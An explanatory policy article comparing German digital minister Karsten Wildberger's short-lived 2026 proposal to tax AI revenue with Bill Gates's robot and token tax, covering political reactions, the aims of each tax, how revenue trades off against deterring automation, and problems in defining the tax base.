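# Karsten Wildberger's AI revenue tax and Bill Gates's robot tax compared

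## What Wildberger proposed in October 2026 and how Gates entered the reports

A robot tax applies to machines that do work people could do, and an AI revenue tax applies to what companies earn from selling artificial intelligence. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, has called for a robot tax for years and renewed the call in August 2026, this time for both robots and AI software. On 13 October 2026 Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told a Berlin newspaper that Germany should tax the revenue from AI and spend the money on changes in the labor market. He described the idea in only a few sentences and was backing away from it by the afternoon. German news sites compared the two proposals the same day. Both men want to raise money for workers whose jobs AI changes. Gates also wants to slow the replacement of people a little, and he has been more specific than Wildberger about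 what he would tax.

Wildberger belongs to the CDU, the conservative party of Chancellor Friedrich Merz. Before entering politics, he ran the electronics retailer behind the MediaMarkt and Saturn stores. Since May 2025 he has led a new federal ministry for digital affairs and the modernization of the state. The finance ministry drafts tax bills, and its head, Lars Klingbeil, belongs to the Social Democrats (SPD), the CDU's coalition partner. Wildberger can propose a tax, but he needs the support of Klingbeil's ministry and the rest of the cabinet to advance it.

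### The interview

Wildberger made the remark in a long conversation with the *Tagesspiegel* about AI in general. Frischholz reported in *Umbau des Arbeitsmarktes finanzieren*, for the technology site ComputerBase, that Wildberger expects AI to bring growth and, in the long run, more jobs than before. He expects occupations to change and people to need retraining in the meantime, and he thinks the companies that profit from AI should help pay for it. His case for a tax therefore rests on the cost of this transition and would hold even if AI caused no net job losses.

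Cornelißen (2026), in *Wildberger und die KI-Steuer*, a commentary on the German AI site KIberblick, gives the fullest version of the central sentence. In English it begins "We have to tax the extremely high revenue from this technology". Wildberger then said that the money could finance the restructuring, and he closed with "das ist auch mein Ansatz" ("that is my approach too"). By restructuring he meant retraining and new kinds of work, for instance in the skilled trades or in care. Both examples are jobs done largely by hand and in person, so he seems to have been thinking of people who leave office work for another occupation, which would take more than a short course in using new software.

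Cornelißen also quotes Wildberger as saying in the interview that where growth and value arise in Germany, companies should pay tax in Germany. Cornelißen considers this a separate issue, the old dispute over where big internet platforms pay tax, which has little to do with AI. That seems right, but Wildberger's two statements fit together if the companies with extremely high revenue are mainly foreign ones selling to German customers, as the rest of the interview suggests. Wildberger called dependence on others in advanced technology the greatest risk facing the country. He named Black Forest Labs, Mistral in Paris, and Aleph Alpha, which has merged with a Canadian start-up, as capable alternatives closer to home. He added that more start-ups had been founded in Germany this year than ever before, especially in AI.

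Those suppliers make the proposal awkward for him. Cornelißen points out that a tax on AI sales would reach Mistral and Black Forest Labs as well as the American companies, unless the law spared the two European firms.

### What a tax needs before anyone can judge it

Wildberger did not specify a tax base, a rate or a timetable. The base is what a tax is charged on, such as sales, profits, wages or units of use, and the rate is the share of the base, or the amount per unit, that the taxpayer owes. Any detailed account of "Wildberger's tax" therefore relies on inference.

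News reports of his remark describe different tax bases. Frischholz wrote of a tax on the revenue of AI companies. dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP* (2026), the financial news agency's report on the interview, states that the minister wants to tax revenue from AI in Germany. Taken literally, the ComputerBase wording would cover everything an AI company sells, including products with no AI in them, while the agency's wording would cover only AI products sold in Germany. The difference is small for a specialist such as Mistral but large for Google, which sells a great deal besides AI. The agency's version is closer to Wildberger's own words, since he spoke of revenue "from this technology", and it is the plain reading of "AI revenue tax".

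He did say *Umsatz*, which means revenue or turnover, and not *Gewinn*, which means profit. The choice of word matters a good deal, if he meant it strictly. Suppose a company sells AI services worth €100 million in Germany and keeps €10 million after its costs. A tax of 3 percent on revenue (a made-up figure, for illustration only) takes €3 million, or 30 percent of the profit. In general the tax takes a share of profit equal to the rate divided by the profit margin:

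$$\text{share of profit taken} = \frac{\text{tax rate on revenue}}{\text{profit margin}}$$

With a margin of 10 percent, the tax takes 0.03/0.10, or 30 percent, of the company's profit. With a margin of 2 percent, it takes 150 percent, so the company pays more in tax than it earned. A company running at a loss still owes the €3 million, though it would owe nothing under a tax on profits. A revenue tax appeals to a finance ministry partly because a company can shift its profits to another country more easily than it can hide its sales to German customers.

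*Umsatz* also appears in *Umsatzsteuer*, the German legal term for value-added tax. AI subscriptions sold to German consumers already carry that tax, so Wildberger must have meant an additional one.

A company can recover some of a tax from its customers by raising prices, and the share it recovers is called pass-through. If a tax adds 60 cents to the cost of supplying a monthly subscription and the price rises by 45 cents, the pass-through is 75 percent. Wildberger wanted the winners from AI to help pay for retraining. If pass-through were high, the people and businesses in Germany that buy AI would pay most of the tax instead, including employers whose staff are to be retrained.

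Gates's proposal, as Fortune (2026) described it, covers robots and AI tokens, the small units of text or other data that AI models process. AI companies often bill their customers by the token. A tax per token would grow with AI use, regardless of price. A tax on revenue depends on how much people pay, so it would raise less if prices fell faster than use rose.

### Who brought up Gates

The comparison with Gates appeared early that morning. ntv's *Wildberger fordert Steuer auf KI-Umsätze* (2026), published at 7:12, set the minister's demand beside a warning about AI from the economist Marcel Fratzscher, who wanted more state control. The post for heise online's *Digitalminister Wildberger will KI-Umsätze in Deutschland besteuern* (2026) followed about an hour later and introduced the story through Gates. According to the post, the Microsoft founder has long called for taxes on robots and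 AI, and the German minister has similar ideas. The word "similar" leaves open whether Wildberger had Gates in mind.

Frischholz went further that evening and wrote that Wildberger was referring to Gates. The quotation in his article stops just before "das ist auch mein Ansatz" ("that is my approach too"), so his readers got the link to Gates without the words that best support it. Those words suggest that somebody else's approach had already come up. Most likely, the interviewer described Gates's proposal and asked Wildberger what he thought of it, but Wildberger could also have mentioned Gates himself a moment earlier. None of these accounts includes the question he was answering, so it is unclear who brought up Gates.

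It matters who brought up Gates's tax. If Wildberger raised it unprompted, he had presumably thought about it and wanted to be heard on it. But he may have endorsed only the part he liked if he was agreeing with an interviewer's suggestion. That would explain why his remark included no design for the tax, and it would lend some support to his later complaint that the debate had cut his statement short.

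On either account, Wildberger's agreement covers less than Gates's whole proposal. The sentence is about where to find money and what to spend it on, and it doesn't mention robots or discouraging employers from replacing workers. German readers may still have come away with too sharp a contrast, because the two men are close on how to use the money. Frischholz explained Gates's tax only as a way to weaken the incentive to replace people with machines, but Gates's essay, in the passage that Fortune quoted, also gives retraining and a stronger safety net as purposes.

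### The retreat

By mid-afternoon Wildberger had changed his message. "I want growth through AI and am not talking about new taxes," he told the broadcasters RTL and ntv, according to the agency report in Unternehmen-Heute's *Wildberger setzt auf KI-Wachstum statt zusätzlicher KI-Steuer*, timed at 16:11. He now suggested letting the growth come first and discussing "the other thing" afterwards. He said the growth would bring in more revenue, which Germany would need, and required no additional tax. Cornelißen, citing the business daily *Handelsblatt*, reports that he said at the Arbeitgebertag, the employers' annual congress, that Germany has enough taxes and that the debate about his remark was a "difficult abridgment" of it.

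Despite the change, Frischholz's article still presented the tax as the minister's position when it went online at 18:40, two and a half hours after the agency report.

Wildberger had not dropped the idea altogether. Asked whether the tech giants in particular should pay, he answered that this was a discussion "we can have", and Cornelißen notes that he did not rule out a tax at a later date. But while he had proposed in the newspaper that AI companies pay for retraining out of their current revenue, on television he said the money would come from future growth, through existing taxes.

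He justified the new order by asking how Germany can tax something when it does not itself command the creation of the value. This is a weak point about tax technique, because value-added tax already applies to foreign companies' sales to German consumers, whether or not Germany could have made the product. It is a better argument about bargaining power, although Wildberger did not spell that out, because a country that depends on a few foreign suppliers has less room to quarrel with them about money.

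His other remarks that afternoon also gave reason to doubt that growth will cover the cost. He said Germany had missed out on too much value creation in platform businesses and payment systems, and had lost jobs and tax revenue as a result. If the same thing happens with AI, the money from a boom in AI sales will go to companies that owe most of their taxes elsewhere. Germany would collect its share only to the extent that its own businesses grew, either by building AI or by using it well. Wildberger concluded that Germany must develop its own technology. One could as easily conclude that it should tax the sales in the meantime, which is roughly what he had told the *Tagesspiegel*.

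### Where the German government stands

SPD members of parliament discussed an excess-profits tax on AI companies at a retreat in early September, before Wildberger made his proposal, Frischholz reports, though their final paper mentioned fair taxation only in general terms. The next CDU politician to support taxing AI was Karin Prien, the minister for family affairs and a deputy party leader, at the end of October. Asked about it, she answered "Natürlich" ("of course") and said that the country had to arrive at new forms of taxation, as quoted in dpa-AFX's *CDU-Vize Prien für KI-Besteuerung* (2026).

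The other politicians' positions come from *Ministerin Prien spricht sich für eine KI-Steuer aus, die Union ist uneins* (SecurityDog, 2026), a forum contributor's summary of an overview by *Tagesschau*, the public broadcaster's news program. The summary is second-hand and gives each politician's views in a line or two.

| Politician or group | Office | Position by the end of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
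| Karsten Wildberger (CDU) | Digital minister | Growth first; a tax is open for discussion later |
| Karin Prien (CDU) | Family minister | In favor of taxing revenue made with AI |
| Katherina Reiche (CDU) | Economics minister | Introduce AI first, tax it afterwards |
| Friedrich Merz (CDU) | Chancellor | Rather critical so far |
| SPD members of parliament | Coalition partner | More open; want fair taxation of profits |

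The CDU is divided, with Prien defending a position that Wildberger had given up. Her version is also broader than his. She told the magazine *Stern* that when value creation runs essentially through AI, the state has to tax it. Her principle would naturally cover an insurer that handles its claims with AI and hardly any staff, whereas a plain AI revenue tax would miss it because it sells no AI. Her concern was different too. SecurityDog writes that her remarks were driven by the expected job losses and the question of what AI means for young people looking for a first job. Young people who never get hired have no old occupation to retrain from.

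The SPD talks about taxing profits. The politicians who want some kind of AI tax therefore disagree on what it should apply to, and the chancellor and the economics minister would rather wait. At the end of October, the coalition had no concrete plans.

The debate also continued outside the government. On 21 November the economics magazine *Surplus* published a for-and-against by Jirmann and Hauser (2026), in *Debatte*, on whether an AI tax is the right answer to job losses and a shaky welfare state. Addressing both is a much larger task than paying for retraining, as Wildberger had proposed. A government can limit the cost of retraining by deciding how many places to fund, but a welfare state funded by charges on wages has to replace any revenue those charges stop bringing in, for as long as the shortfall lasts.

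Wildberger returned to the subject in the following days and tried to slow the debate, according to *Wildberger bremst Debatte um KI-Abgabe* (2026), a news report of 24 November. He now regarded a tax on AI as only a long-term option, because AI first had to come into use. Reiche had taken the same position in October.

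## What Gates proposes and how far the two aims differ

Gates spoke in favor of a robot tax in February 2017 in *Bill Gates*, an interview for the business site Quartz. Delaney (2017) asked what he thought of taxing the installation of a robot in a factory to pay for training the workers it displaced, and Gates answered that there would certainly be taxes related to automation. The reasons he gave still underlie his proposal, although he has since changed his mind about some of the details.

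### The 2017 interview

Gates began with the example of a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work a year and pays income tax and social security tax on the earnings. If a robot comes in to do the same job, he said, "you'd think that we'd tax the robot at a similar level".

Gates gave no figure, and the closest he has come to naming a rate is his suggestion to tax robots "at a similar level" to the workers they replace. A single American without children who earned $50,000 in 2017 owed about $5,600 in federal income tax, and the worker and employer together owed about $7,700 in payroll taxes. A robot tax at that level would therefore have cost the factory roughly $13,000 a year for each worker it replaced.

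Gates wanted the tax to help pay for work that automation would free people to do, such as looking after the elderly, teaching smaller classes and helping children with special needs. He saw an immense shortage of people for this work, and thought a country that managed to move workers into it would have both everything the robots made and better care. Governments pay for much of this work, so they could not afford to lose income tax when robots replaced workers. Gates did not expect businesses to take on this role instead, because much of the labor would have to go to helping people on lower incomes.

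Gates discussed slowing automation only when Delaney asked whether a tax could avoid discouraging innovation. He answered that governments should accept a higher tax and "even slow down the speed of that adoption somewhat". The delay would give them time to learn which communities automation hit hardest, which transition programs worked and how much funding the programs needed. He expected machines to become good enough for warehouse work, driving and room cleaning at about the same time, within 20 years. Quartz's *The robot that takes your job should pay taxes, says Bill Gates* described the aim as slowing the spread of automation "at least temporarily".

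Gates was flexible about what to tax. He thought part of the money could come from the profits companies make by saving labor and part from some type of robot tax, according to Fox News' *Robots that steal human jobs should pay taxes, Gates says* (2017).

### The 2026 essay and interviews

*The choices we make about AI now are critical* (Gates, 26 August 2026) contains three proposals for managing the arrival of AI. Gates gives the highest priority to new national and international institutions. He also wants to keep some jobs for people, an idea he calls "Human Reserved". The tax comes last, and he describes it as one wise part of the response.

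Gates now wants to tax AI tokens as well as robots. Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*, quotes the central passage of his proposal. Gates claims that payroll taxes and the immediate write-off of machines nudge employers toward replacing people. A tax, he writes, would "slow the rush away from human labor a little". The revenue would pay for retraining and a stronger safety net. He adds that the tax should spare the "purely beneficial uses of AI", such as making medicine and education cheaper.

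Gates describes the budget problem before any of this in the full text, which is also available in Italian as *L'era turbolenta dell'AI è arrivata. Le scelte che facciamo ora sono fondamentali*. People who lose their jobs need retraining and other support but pay less income tax, so public revenue falls just when the demand for help is greatest. Gates would direct the help to workers who lose their jobs to AI and robots, people whose hours or wages shrink, and the places where the losses are concentrated. He introduces that list with the words "However we raise money for more assistance", so the spending would matter to him even if the money came from another tax.

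In his interviews Gates put more weight on deterring automation. He told *The New York Times* that companies were following market incentives, which may not lead to the best result for everyone else. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), which carried the interview, describes his "token tax" as a way to make replacing people more expensive and to help those who lose work. The newsletter Tech Brew mentions only the first purpose in its account of his media tour. German readers therefore had good reason to see the Gates tax as a way to slow automation.

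Gates has become less sure about where displaced workers can go. In 2017 he wanted to move them into care and teaching. Now he writes in *Guest essay*, an abridged English reprint, that nobody can tell a 55-year-old who has spent a career in construction to work in elder care and expect that person to find it fulfilling. Wildberger's two examples of new work were care and the skilled trades. Gates still sees a need for human caregivers, but he doubts that every displaced worker can become one, and he expects robots to start competing with people on some construction tasks by the end of the decade.

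Gates has also moved closer to prohibition. In 2017 he said taxing automation was better than banning some elements of it. The "Human Reserved" idea would keep machines out of certain roles altogether, or phase them in over years or decades.

Gates does not specify a rate, a starting date or a way to tell beneficial uses from harmful ones. Like Wildberger's, his proposal lacks the detail a finance ministry would need to draft a bill.

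### The aims compared

| Aim | Wildberger, October 2026 | Gates, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for retraining | Yes | Yes |
| Help people into new kinds of work | Yes, for instance in skilled trades or care | Partly, through retraining; he named care and teaching in 2017 |
| Strengthen the safety net | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Make up for lost income tax | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Slow the replacement of workers | Not mentioned | Yes, "a little" |
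| Collect tax where the value arises | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Spare clearly beneficial uses | Not mentioned | Yes |

Wildberger might well accept a stronger safety net, even though he left that aim out. He would probably reject slowing the use of AI, because he has argued for the opposite all year. "We are embracing it at full speed," he told Euronews (2026) in February, speaking mainly about AI in government. In an interview of 1 December, published in Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wildberger erwartet kräftigen Wachstumsschub durch KI*, he complained that Germany was too slow to put AI to work, in business as well as in the state. Gates used nearly the same words to criticise AI companies, telling *The New York Times* that they were "just full speed ahead".

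The revenue matters to both men, and Wildberger has consistently said the state needs it. In March he told the *Neue Osnabrücker Zeitung* that if Germany became a leading user of AI, the economy would grow strongly and the state would collect more tax. "Higher tax revenue is essential so we can invest in reshaping employment," he said, according to the news site osna.fm. He did not ask for a new tax then, and he returned to that position when he retreated in October. In December he again said that the technology should first be used to create growth, and that the growth should then be used to help people through the change.

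### What each man expects to happen to jobs

Wildberger and Gates largely agree on which jobs AI will change first. Wildberger named programming, customer service and routine legal tasks in a newspaper article summarized in osna.fm's *German Digital Minister Warns AI Will Rapidly Reshape Germany’s Job Market*, and expected noticeable effects on the labor market within the year. Gates lists sales and customer support, software engineering and paralegal work. Both also worry about young people. Gates fears there will be fewer entry-level jobs, and Wildberger, in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung interview, calls young people's first step into work a task for a generation, because some industries have become more reluctant to hire.

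Wildberger and Gates disagree about how many jobs there will be afterwards. In October Wildberger expected more jobs than before in the long run. In December he called growth rates beyond the forecast four or five percent "totally realistic" (in translation) and said he could imagine many new jobs in that scenario, if Germany used AI far more than it does now. Gates also expects some new jobs, but many fewer than exist today without the right policies.

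Wildberger's forecast depends on Germany adopting AI quickly, and Gates's on the world failing to prepare, so both could come true. In the interview carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, though, Gates accepted that past breakthroughs had created more jobs than they destroyed, but said he could not believe it would happen again. He reasoned that when Americans moved from farms to offices, the change took generations and the new jobs needed human thinking. AI can do some of that thinking, and he expects it to reach many industries within about a decade, so no industry will have room for the people who leave the others.

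An economy can grow by 5 percent without employment rising if machines do all the additional work, so growth alone does not settle this disagreement. Wildberger's forecast depends on growth creating work that customers still want people to do, or that machines cannot do as cheaply. However, he also said in March that industry's time as a "job-making machine" was coming to an end.

Germany's employment agency expects something in between. Its head, Andrea Nahles, predicts that AI will eliminate 800,000 German jobs within 15 years and create a similar number, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Nahles* (2026). That comes to about 53,000 lost jobs a year in a country with roughly 46 million workers. If she is right, Germany would steadily have people to retrain and jobs to retrain them for. Such a gradual change would be little reason to slow the whole economy's use of AI.

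Retraining helps only if there are vacancies afterwards. Under Wildberger's forecast there would be, and the state would mainly need money for courses and for people's living costs while they attend. Under Gates's forecast, many people would finish a course and still find no job. They would need income support for longer, and each year that automation was delayed would keep some of them in work. This difference in forecasts explains much of the difference in aims. Wildberger also has a reason to dislike any measure that slows automation, because it would hold back the growth he expects to pay for the transition.

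### Why deterrence costs revenue

A tax brings in its rate multiplied by the base that remains after people have reacted to it:

$$R = t \times B(t)$$

Here *R* is the revenue, *t* is the rate, and *B(t)* is the base left at that rate. Suppose, for illustration, that companies spend €10 billion a year on AI services and the government introduces a 10 percent tax. If spending stayed the same, the tax would bring in €1 billion. If spending fell by 5 percent, €9.5 billion would remain and the tax would bring in €950 million. If spending fell by half, the tax would deter much more AI use and bring in €500 million, little more than half as much as in the previous case.

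The conflict grows as the tax rate rises. The next table extends both cases, assuming for simplicity that spending falls in proportion to the rate. Each percentage point of tax reduces spending by 0.5 percent of its original level in the weak reaction and by 5 percent in the strong one.

| Tax rate | Spending left, weak reaction | Revenue | Spending left, strong reaction | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
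| 5% | €9.75 billion | €488 million | €7.5 billion | €375 million |
| 10% | €9.5 billion | €950 million | €5 billion | €500 million |
| 15% | €9.25 billion | €1,388 million | €2.5 billion | €375 million |

With the strong reaction, revenue peaks at 10 percent. A minister who only wanted money would stop there, but one who mainly wanted to slow the use of AI might go on to 15 percent, giving up €125 million to cut spending on AI by another quarter of its original level. A 5 percent tax raises as much as a 15 percent tax but leaves three times as much AI in use. With the weak reaction, revenue keeps rising with the rate, which would suit Wildberger, but even a 15 percent tax reduces AI use by only 7.5 percent, which does little for Gates's second aim.

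How strongly employers react to a robot tax depends on how close the robot's cost is to the worker's wage. Gates mentions a worker paid $20 an hour who loses the job to a robot that costs $10 an hour. A 10 percent tax would raise the robot's cost to $11, so the employer would still choose the robot, and the government would collect a dollar an hour without saving the job. If the robot cost $19 an hour, the same tax would raise its cost to $20.90 and the worker would stay, but the government would collect no robot tax. Gates expects the price of robots to fall dramatically. As that happens, fewer robots will cost nearly as much as the workers they could replace, and a percentage tax that at first slows automation slightly will end up mostly raising money.

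A shrinking tax base does not prove that the tax has saved jobs, either, because the government can lose revenue without any worker benefiting. Companies might buy AI through a foreign subsidiary, run a free model on their own computers, or give up uses that never threatened anyone's job.

### How a government would set a corrective rate

Gates's point about market incentives is the standard argument for a corrective tax, which discourages an activity that harms others. The British economist Arthur Pigou developed this argument in the 1920s. An employer deciding whether to replace a worker compares the wage with the cost of the machine, but does not count the unemployment benefit the state will pay, the months the worker will spend looking for another job, or the trade local shops will lose. Gates also cites research suggesting that factory closures contribute to opioid deaths in parts of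 the United States. A corrective tax charges the employer for such harms, so the right rate equals the harm that one more replacement does to others.

Part of the lost wage goes to customers as lower prices or to owners as higher profits, so an estimate of the harm to society should include only the part that nobody else gains.

Suppose each replacement does €10,000 of harm (again an invented figure). One company would save €6,000 by replacing a worker, and another would save €15,000. Without a tax, both go ahead, although the first replacement does €4,000 more harm than it saves. A tax of €10,000 stops the first replacement but allows the second, which saves €5,000 more than the harm it does. The government can then use the €10,000 it collects to help the second worker. A tax of €20,000 would stop both replacements and lose that €5,000 gain, while a tax of €5,000 would allow both.

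The harm may be large for an older worker in a town with one big employer and small for a young programmer in Berlin. Some machines do no harm of this kind. Pringle recalls that Robert Seamans, a professor at New York University's business school, objected in 2017 that robots complement labor in some cases, so taxing them would reduce hiring and slow wage growth. For those machines the corrective tax would be zero or even a subsidy. Gates's exception for medicine and education deals with this roughly, but a hospital might use AI both to improve diagnoses and to replace its billing clerks.

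The corrective rate also doesn't depend on how much money the government needs. If companies still make 60,000 replacements a year after paying the €10,000 tax, the government collects €600 million. If its retraining programs cost €1 billion, it is €400 million short. Raising the rate would block replacements that do more good than harm, and it might not raise the missing money if companies reacted strongly enough. If retraining cost only €300 million, cutting the rate to match would let harmful replacements through. The rule Gates suggested in 2017, taxing the robot about as heavily as the worker, would give a third rate based on the revenue the state has lost, and the three rates would match only by chance.

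The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen made the general point in the 1950s that a government with several independent targets needs at least as many independent policy tools. Gates proposes more than one tool. Reserving certain jobs for people would protect those jobs directly, whatever the tax rate, and his essay leaves room for other ways of raising the money. A government that followed him could set the token tax at its best estimate of the harm and cover any shortfall from general taxation.

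### When one tax can serve both aims

The aims are compatible as long as the government does not seek too much deterrence. In the strong-reaction case above, raising the tax from 5 to 10 percent reduces AI use and brings in more money. Revenue falls only if the tax rises past the peak, where further deterrence reduces the money raised. Gates wants to slow replacement "a little", which suggests a tax well below that point, though nobody can be sure where the peak is until employers have reacted to an actual tax.

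In a growing market, a tax can also slow the growth of AI use while its revenue rises. If spending on AI would have risen from €10 billion to €15 billion in a year without the tax, a 10 percent tax that cut the new total by 5 percent would leave €14.25 billion in spending and bring in about €1.4 billion.

Lost revenue is also not always a failure, because lower public spending can offset some of it. When the tax leads an employer to keep a worker, the government collects no robot tax on that replacement, but the worker goes on paying income tax and social contributions and does not need retraining. If the replacement would have brought in €2,000 in robot tax and the retraining would have cost €10,000, the government is €8,000 better off, even before counting the worker's taxes. This holds only where the tax keeps someone in work. If the company instead moves its AI spending where it can't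 be taxed, the state loses the revenue and still has to retrain the worker.

The calculation is less favorable for Wildberger, because he wants companies to use more AI. Deterring them would work against his aim even if the tax revenue held up. The best tax for him would take money from AI sellers without raising their customers' prices, and a revenue tax does that only if sellers pass little of it on to customers.

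## What would be taxed: AI sales, tokens, robots or value added

Faivre and Cen (2026) argue in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that the closer a tax base is to the harmful activity, the better the tax corrects behavior, and the closer it is to profits or revenue, the better it funds something else. By that rule, taxing tokens and robots suits Gates's wish to slow the replacement of workers, and taxing revenue suits Wildberger's wish to fund retraining. Either tax also requires somebody to file a return and a tax office that can check it. The two proposals are more similar on those practical points than they look, and several German critics would rather tax something else.

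### AI sales

Wildberger left the design open. The obvious template is the digital services tax, which large technology companies pay on their revenue from users in one country, whether or not they make a profit. France introduced one in 2019, at 3 percent, for companies with more than €750 million in worldwide revenue from the taxed services and more than €25 million in France. In April 2025, Bavaria's digital minister, Fabian Mehring, proposed a German tax focused on groups with annual revenue above €750 million, according to the Bayerische Staatsregierung press release *Digitalminister Mehring* (2025). He wanted it mainly as leverage in the dispute over American tariffs.

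Under this template, the seller files the return and pays the tax. An AI company would add up its sales to users in Germany, identifying them by their billing addresses or their devices' IP addresses. This is simple for a private subscriber in Hamburg, but harder for a Munich manufacturer that buys licenses for staff in five countries, or a Berlin software firm that builds an American model into a product it sells worldwide. The law would have to specify whether the user is the company that pays for the model or the person who types the question.

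The revenue threshold exempts start-ups. It would probably spare Black Forest Labs, one of the European companies Wildberger praised, without an exemption based on nationality, which EU law would make difficult. But Wildberger wants European providers to grow, and one whose revenue passed €750 million would start to pay. If the tax then applied to all its German sales, a company with €100 million in German sales would suddenly owe €3 million at a rate of 3 percent. A tax-free allowance for every company would reduce that jump, but it would also slightly lower the tax on the largest companies.

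In their motion for a German digital tax, the Greens argued that Amazon, Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are among the most profitable companies in the world but pay single-digit tax rates in Germany (Deutscher Bundestag, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Finanzausschusses*, 2026). The *Positionspapier zur Einführung einer Digitalabgabe* (2026) from BVDW, the digital industry's association, accepts fair competition and digital sovereignty as goals but rejects a blanket levy on revenue as too blunt a way to reach them. Trautvetter (2025) asks in *Die Digitalabgabe* whether a German levy on digital companies would hit the right ones and whether consumers would end up paying. An AI revenue tax would raise both questions, as well as the harder question of what to include in the tax base.

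### What counts as AI revenue

Cornelißen expects permanent disputes over the boundary, because in a few years almost every piece of software will contain a model. Suppose a company sells an office suite for €20 a month and an AI assistant for another €10. A 3 percent tax on the assistant would be 30 cents. The company could merge the two into a single €30 suite and declare that the AI accounts for €1 of the price, which would cut the tax to 3 cents. If the tax office taxed the whole suite instead, the tax would be 90 cents, most of it on word processing and spreadsheets.

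Germany already taxes the parts of some bundles separately. Food and drink carry different rates of value-added tax, so a fast-food restaurant has to divide the price of a set menu between the burger and the cola. It can do this because it also sells them separately. An AI feature that sorts e-mail or corrects spelling usually has no price of its own, and the seller's internal estimate of its worth is hard to disprove. Telephone companies may soon sell bundles that add to the problem. *Token-as-a-Utility* (2026), a technical paper on metering AI services, predicts a product that combines a broadband connection with an allowance of AI use.

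Faivre and Cen suggest taxing the products that companies market as AI. Officials would then not have to define AI, and companies would have a reason not to exaggerate. This might work for a specialist firm whose investors and customers expect AI. But an established software company could rename its "AI assistant" a "smart assistant" to avoid the tax. Faivre and Cen warn that firms would relabel systems or make small design changes to stay outside a legal boundary.

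Some AI is never sold. A free chatbot funded by advertising earns advertising revenue, which a narrow AI revenue tax would not cover, though an existing type of digital services tax would. A bank that runs a model on its own computers to check loan applications has no AI revenue from it, even if the model replaces many clerks. Google likewise earns no AI revenue when it uses its own models to run its advertising business.

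The tax would also favor companies that both develop a model and sell the finished service. If a developer sells access to its model for €40 to a software firm, which builds it into a service and sells that for €100, a 3 percent tax takes €1.20 from the developer and €3 from the software firm, or €4.20 in total. A company that does both pays only €3. Value-added tax avoids this by letting each business deduct the tax it has paid on its purchases. An AI revenue tax could allow the same deduction, but then it would fall entirely on sales to private customers, and employers would buy AI free of the tax.

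### Taxing revenue without profit

A 3 percent tax on sales takes 30 percent of the profit of a company with a 10 percent margin, but only 7.5 percent of the profit of a company with a 40 percent margin. A profit tax would take the same share from both. Relative to profit, a revenue tax is therefore lightest on the companies that make the most from each euro of sales. This is an odd result given that Wildberger wants the winners to pay, although a threshold would at least exempt small companies with thin margins.

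A company can owe a revenue tax even when it makes no profit. Anthropic, the American developer of the AI model Claude, had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, as Fortune reported in November from a securities filing. It would have owed no profit tax on that quarter, but an illustrative 3 percent tax on all its revenue would have come to $510 million and nearly doubled the loss, to about $1.08 billion.

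Germany could claim only its share of such a sum. If 3 percent of the revenue came from German users, again an invented figure, the German charge would be $15.3 million. Companies pay profit tax by the year, and Anthropic had made an operating profit in the second quarter, so it could still have owed some profit tax for 2026 as a whole. Losses usually reduce the taxable profit of other years too, but they don't reduce a revenue tax.

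Whether an unprofitable AI company should pay a revenue tax depends on why it has no profit. Anthropic mainly blamed expensive short-term contracts for computing power, which it needs to meet growing demand, and its owners can get richer from that growth long before the company reports a steady profit. A small reseller of AI services with no profit may simply be struggling. Wildberger's phrase about extremely high revenue fits Anthropic well, but a loss-making company would have to use investors' money or raise prices to pay for German retraining.

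### Tokens

Gates wants to tax tokens but has not said whether he would charge a fixed amount per token or a percentage of the price. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), three engineering researchers at Oxford, work out the percentage version in *Position*. At a 10 percent rate, an AI company would owe the government 10 cents on a customer's $1 bill for tokens. The company would pay the tax in the customer's country, regardless of where the computers are, and only if its revenue exceeded a threshold.

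This is almost an AI revenue tax. It covers sales by the token and leaves open how to treat flat monthly subscriptions, but the tax return would list the same customers and mostly the same invoices. If Gates meant a percentage, his proposal and Wildberger's would tax almost the same thing and differ in their rates and exemptions.

A fixed charge per token has a different effect from a percentage tax as prices fall. Suppose a million tokens cost €10 and the tax is €1. If the price drops to €2, the fixed charge rises from a tenth of the price to half of it, while a 10 percent tax falls to 20 cents. If customers then use five times as many tokens, their total spending and the revenue from the percentage tax return to their original levels, but the fixed charge brings in five times as much. *Token-as-a-Utility* reports that China's National Data Administration counted more than 140 trillion tokens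 a day by March 2026, up from about 100 billion in early 2024. At that pace, a parliament would need to revise a fixed charge per token almost every year.

Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing computing operations, the main alternative, because tokens track the work that AI displaces more closely. In their example, a developer improves a model so that it writes the same 1,000-token website code with half the computation. The code replaces as much human work as before and the number of tokens stays the same, but a tax on computation falls by half. However, this argument supports only a fixed charge per token, because under their own percentage design the tax would also fall by half if the developer halved its price to pass on the saving.

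A fixed charge needs a unit that means the same everywhere, and a token doesn't. Each developer splits text into tokens differently, and the same sentence gives different counts in different languages, so people writing in German could pay more than people writing in English for the same request. A token from a small model that sorts e-mail is also worth far less than one from a large model that drafts a contract. *Token-as-a-Utility* proposes a standard unit based on the computing resources needed to read a request and write the answer. However, a server handles many requests together, and the computing resources each one uses depend on the others in the batch. The paper proves that exact metering of single requests is impossible under these conditions, so its metering has stated margins of error.

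A token tax also depends on honest counting. An AI company can charge its customers for too many tokens and report too few to the tax office. Many models also write out reasoning before they answer, which outside auditors can't see. Irwin and colleagues would have the cloud companies that run the models check the counts, though a cloud company that also owns the model would be checking itself. The cloud companies would first estimate the count from outside and, if that failed, apply an average rate for the type of model. As a last resort, the AI company would have to open its systems to auditors. The researchers concede that nobody has yet solved the technical problems of the first two steps, which leaves the intrusive last one.

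A percentage tax avoids much of this trouble because a tax office can compare invoices with payments instead of counting anything. German businesses already declare services bought from abroad in their value-added tax returns, but they do not separate AI from other software.

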